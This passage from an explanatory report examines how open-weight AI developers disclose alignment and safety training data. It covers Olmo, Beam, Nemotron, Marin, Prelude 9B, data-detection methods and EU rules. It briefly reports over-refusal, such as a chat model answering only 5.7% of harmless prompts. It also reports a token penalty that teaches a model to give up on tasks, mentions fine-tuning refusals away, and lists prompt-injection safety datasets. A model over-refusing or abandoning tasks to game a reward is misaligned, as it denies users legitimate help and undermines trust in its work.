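That is almost as high as Olmo 3.1 Think's 83.6. In the same comparison, the K2-V2 chat model scored 88.5, even though it answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. A high average can therefore reflect either good judgement or a general habit of refusing. The individual tests show that Olmo 3.1 Think did gain some judgement. It refused far more of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and still answered 92.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99.7%.

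The tests also overlap with the training material. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak supply both SFT prompts and test prompts, and the WildGuard classifier grades the responses in all six tests. Some of the score may come from training on these collections. However, the model's score on StrongReject, a jailbreak test that Ai2 didn't use during development, also rose from 80.8 to 90.5 during the extended run.

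Another test outside the average consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The model answered 59.8% of them correctly after SFT and 67.3% after extended RL, even though it had also become better at refusing harmful requests.

Ettinger and colleagues don't explain the jump to 83.6. They credit the longer run with improvements in maths, reasoning and instruction following, and say that scores on most other benchmarks hardly changed. The 104,869 RL prompts fall into four categories: precise instructions, maths, coding and general chat.

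Some safety prompts may have been in the chat category, though. It includes 7,129 prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, which contained the safety collections. Ai2 removed maths and code prompts from the chat data, along with some that were too easy or too noisy, but it doesn't mention removing safety prompts. If safety prompts made up about 12% of the sample, as they probably did in Tülu 3 as a whole, there would be roughly 850. For prompts with a reference answer, a judge model scored Olmo's response against that answer. Where the reference was a refusal, Olmo would have received a higher reward for refusing, and a longer training run would have reinforced those refusals more times.

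Alternatively, the model may have become safer without any such prompts, for example because training on precise instructions made it more sensitive to what a user was asking for. Ai2 has released the RL data, so other researchers could look for refusals among the reference answers and repeat the run without them.

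## What do open releases leave undisclosed?

Open releases range from little more than the weights to nearly everything used to build the model, and the more a developer publishes, the more outsiders can check about how the model was aligned. For example, outsiders can search Olmo 3's RL data for refusals, but for most open-weight models only the developer can do this.

DeepSeek and Alibaba release model weights under permissive licences but don't publish their training data. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen under Apache 2.0, both of which let people use, modify and sell the weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

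### Weights, with or without a report

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. With the weights alone, outsiders can still send a model harmful requests and count the refusals, fine-tune it to see how quickly the refusals disappear, or study its internal activations. They can also read the files that come with the weights. For example, Willison (2026) found two reasoning settings, high and off, in the chat template for Tencent's Hy4 Preview, an open-weight model from August 2026.

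Behavioural tests don't show why a model behaves as it does. If a model refuses 90% of the prompts in a jailbreak test, it may have learned to recognise dangerous requests, or its SFT data may have included the test's own prompts. It is hard for an outsider to tell which from the weights.

The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* provides what its developers call the complete training recipe, so other groups can repeat the procedure and see whether they get a similar model. But INTELLECT-3 started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight base model from Zhipu, and the recipe covers only the training after that. If the model learned an unwanted behavior from Zhipu's data, repeating the recipe would reproduce the behavior without revealing its source. Some reports also omit details of the fine-tuning stage. Upstage's, for example, does not disclose the composition of its SFT data.

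### What Reflection AI published with Beam

The American company Reflection AI released Beam in October 2026 with more tools than most open-weight models but no full account of its data. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) gives its size as 501 billion parameters and its licence as Apache 2.0. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists code templates for fine-tuning, ready-made configurations for running the model, and tools that measure how fine-tuning changes its abilities and safety guardrails.

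The "recipes" in that title are for customers who want to adapt Beam, so they aren't a record of how Reflection trained it. Turing Post reports that the company did not release its complete pretraining data or training pipeline.

Reflection did publish some figures about RL, including that Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. The company also penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a naive version of this penalty makes a model learn to give up on the task, because that uses fewer tokens. The published figures don't show how many of the tasks, if any, concerned safety.

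A company that fine-tunes Beam on its own documents can still use the safety tools to check whether refusals have weakened. If they have, the company can't mix the original safety examples back in, because it doesn't have them.

### Partial data from Nvidia

Nvidia publishes much more. In the model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Nvidia (2026) says it is releasing the final pretraining and post-training data. Anyone can access a sample, but people have to apply for access to the remaining code, maths and multilingual data. The main pretraining collections on the card total about 12 trillion tokens, whereas the model trained on more than 20 trillion. Repeated passes over the same data could explain the difference.

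The card also lists well over a hundred synthetic datasets, usually with their source material and the models that generated them, but it marks many of the sizes "undisclosed". Five of the post-training entries concern safety.

| Subject | Size | Source material | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 44,091 | Nvidia's safety SFT data | Gemma 3 4B, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, GPT-OSS-120B |
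| Safety in other languages | 132,067 | Safety SFT data from Nemotron Ultra | Riva-Translate-4B |
| General safety, second set | Undisclosed | Four safety collections and a set of invented personas | DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-120B and four others |
| Instructions hidden in material that an agent reads | Undisclosed | In-house | Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B |
| Malicious code and agent security | Undisclosed | In-house | Undisclosed |

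The sizes are presumably numbers of examples. Three of the five are missing, so a reader of the card can't calculate a safety share like the 4% for Olmo 3 Think, though people with access to the data may be able to count some of the examples. The teachers' names are useful even without the sizes, because the choice of teacher may affect how often a model refuses. The two sets about agents have the least documentation, which is unfortunate because Nvidia recommends the model for long-running autonomous agents.

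Some of the data came from outside companies. The card lists a set of command-line tasks from Mercor and a maths set from Turing as "purchased dataset", where it would otherwise name the generating model.

### Marin Snowball and its fourteen models

Olmo 3 and Marin are fully open. Open Athena, the non-profit-funded laboratory behind Marin, released the latest Marin model, Snowball v0.1, on 29 October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes it as a model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token, trained on 10 trillion tokens. In Marin's own tests, it ranked close to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and the difference was not statistically significant. Feuer puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

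The project made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball and recorded the data, code and reasoning behind each one. The released version's family tree contains 14 of them, joined by 15 links. Each link is one of four kinds of step:

- SFT
- RL with rewards that a program can check
- final-token preference optimization, a form of preference tuning that compares possible next tokens instead of whole responses
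- merging, which combines the weights of several models into one

At least one of the 14 models must have had more than one parent, as a merged model does. If each had come from a single earlier model, there would be at most 14 links, even counting the link from the base model.

Averaging model weights makes a single SFT figure ambiguous. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10 billion tokens and copies it. One copy gets another 4 billion tokens of SFT, the other gets only RL, and the developer then averages their weights. The merged model's SFT total is 14 billion tokens if we count all the data that contributed to it, 12 billion if we average the two parents' totals, and 10 billion if we count only the data both parents were trained on. All three counts are valid, but they give different SFT shares.

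A single total also leaves out the order of the steps. SFT that comes after RL can repair a weakness or undo a gain, and Feuer reports that most of the intermediate models got worse on at least some benchmarks. With a record of each step, an outsider could run a refusal test on successive models to find where the refusal rate changed, which isn't possible with only the final weights.

### Prelude 9B and what is still missing

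OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released its first model in early December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* lists the base model, intermediate checkpoints, training code, logs, test results and data, all under Apache 2.0. The model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, though English, maths and code make up 80% of the mix.

The consortium behind Prelude 9B is still preparing one part of the training data for publication, from roughly the last 2 trillion tokens, when it lowered the learning rate. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) notes that researchers can compare the model before and after this phase but can't yet reconstruct the whole run.

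Yano and colleagues found that models pretrained without learning rate decay did better after SFT. Alignment researchers could now fine-tune both versions of Prelude on the same safety data and see which one keeps its refusals longer. Any difference could also come from the 2 trillion additional tokens the later version was trained on.

Prelude has had no instruction tuning or safety training, so there is no alignment data to disclose yet. The OpenEuroLLM consortium promises a post-trained version within weeks, which will be a better test of its openness. *OELLM's Deliverables*, the project's schedule, lists the final dataset for July 2027 and the final models and training report for January 2028.

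### Can outsiders recover the data from the model?

Secrecy about training data would matter less if researchers could tell from a model's weights whether it had trained on a given text. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested how well existing methods do this. They put the Olmo 3 7B base model through SFT, preference tuning and RL on about 2.5 million examples. At each stage, they held back 250 examples from each of four subjects, such as maths and coding, and compared them with 250 that the model had trained on.

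Thirteen detection methods were scored by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen training example as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. The best method averaged 0.558, where guessing scores 0.5. It uses the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, since those probabilities should be higher in text from the training data.

The average for the same method differs by stage, at about 0.66 across the four subjects after SFT, 0.52 after preference tuning and 0.50 after RL. SFT data therefore leaves a weak trace, strongest for general questions and answers at 0.758, but RL prompts leave almost none. These methods are not much use for a single response, but weak evidence from thousands of examples might reveal that a developer had used a particular dataset, if the investigator had similar unseen examples for comparison.

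Zhang and colleagues could run this test only because Ai2 had published a realistic dataset and a base model to train on it. Open data also lets users trace a model's behaviour to possible sources. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool searches the training data for passages that match a response word for word. If Olmo gives a strange warning about a harmless recipe, a user can look for the same warning in the data. A match doesn't prove that the example caused the behaviour, because thousands of differently worded examples may have had more influence. A stronger test is to remove the suspected examples and train again, which takes much less compute for SFT than for pretraining.

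Open releases also let outsiders improve a model. Feuer describes how researchers at other institutions taught Snowball to correct its own mistakes and used a new form of SFT to make it better at command-line tasks.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known comparison of developers' openness is an annual index that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty of them concern training data, including its size, its main sources and whether outsiders can access it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

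Developers of open models scored above average as a group, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Whether a company's model can be downloaded is therefore a poor indicator of how much the company discloses.

The overall average fell partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team made several indicators stricter and that some newly added companies scored very low. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points, compared with 2 for Amazon and 5 for Anthropic under the same changes. The index also covers subjects other than data, such as energy use and usage policies, so a company's total is only a rough guide to its openness about SFT.

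### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template has sections for public datasets, privately obtained data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Developers have to list the websites they scraped the most content from, but not individual works.

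The summary has to cover pretraining and post-training. In the section on synthetic data, developers are supposed to name the models that generated it, so a developer that fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's responses should list R1. That section could be the most useful part of the summary for anyone interested in alignment.

The template is much less helpful on quantities, because developers report the total amount of text in one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Llama 2's 2 trillion pretraining tokens and K2-Horizon's 330 billion SFT tokens. Developers don't have to give a separate figure for SFT, so nobody could calculate an SFT share from a summary. They can also describe smaller public datasets in general terms without naming them, and most SFT datasets are small compared with pretraining data.

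A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from writing the technical documentation the Act requires, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because it requires a separate agreement from companies with more than $20 million in revenue that sell access to the model, as Marshall reports.

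Prelude's model card already includes the summary, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026). The summary adds little because the consortium publishes most of the data anyway. It should matter more for developers that publish only weights, although models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Reasons for withholding data

Competition is the most straightforward reason. According to Particle News' *Nvidia leads 2 billion round for Reflection AI*, before Beam's release Reflection planned to publish the weights but keep its datasets and training pipelines proprietary so that it could sell services to companies and governments. Good post-training data is also expensive. Feuer says that very little high-quality RL data is public and that other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers, data they may have no right to pass on. But a developer can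 disclose a good deal without giving its data away. For example, a competitor would struggle to turn a breakdown like the one for Domyn-Small into a dataset.

Copyright is a stronger reason for secrecy about pretraining. Authors can search a public dataset for their own work and sue, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. To those authors, being able to find their work and sue is a reason to require disclosure. Copyright is less of a concern for SFT data because other models now generate most of it.

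OpenAI, Google and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, so a developer that broke these terms would have good reason to hide it. Yet Nvidia names GPT-5.5 as the source of one post-training dataset, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as sources of another, so at least some companies can evidently disclose their use of closed models. Developers can also avoid these restrictions by using permissively licensed open-weight models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, to generate responses.

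The last reason is misuse, since safety data contains harmful requests and jailbreaks that an attacker could study for gaps. This argument is fairly weak for an open-weight model, because an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away without seeing the data. It is stronger for examples that contain dangerous technical details. But a developer could withhold those examples, or limit access to them as Nvidia does for some of its data, and still publish how many safety examples it used and which model wrote the responses.
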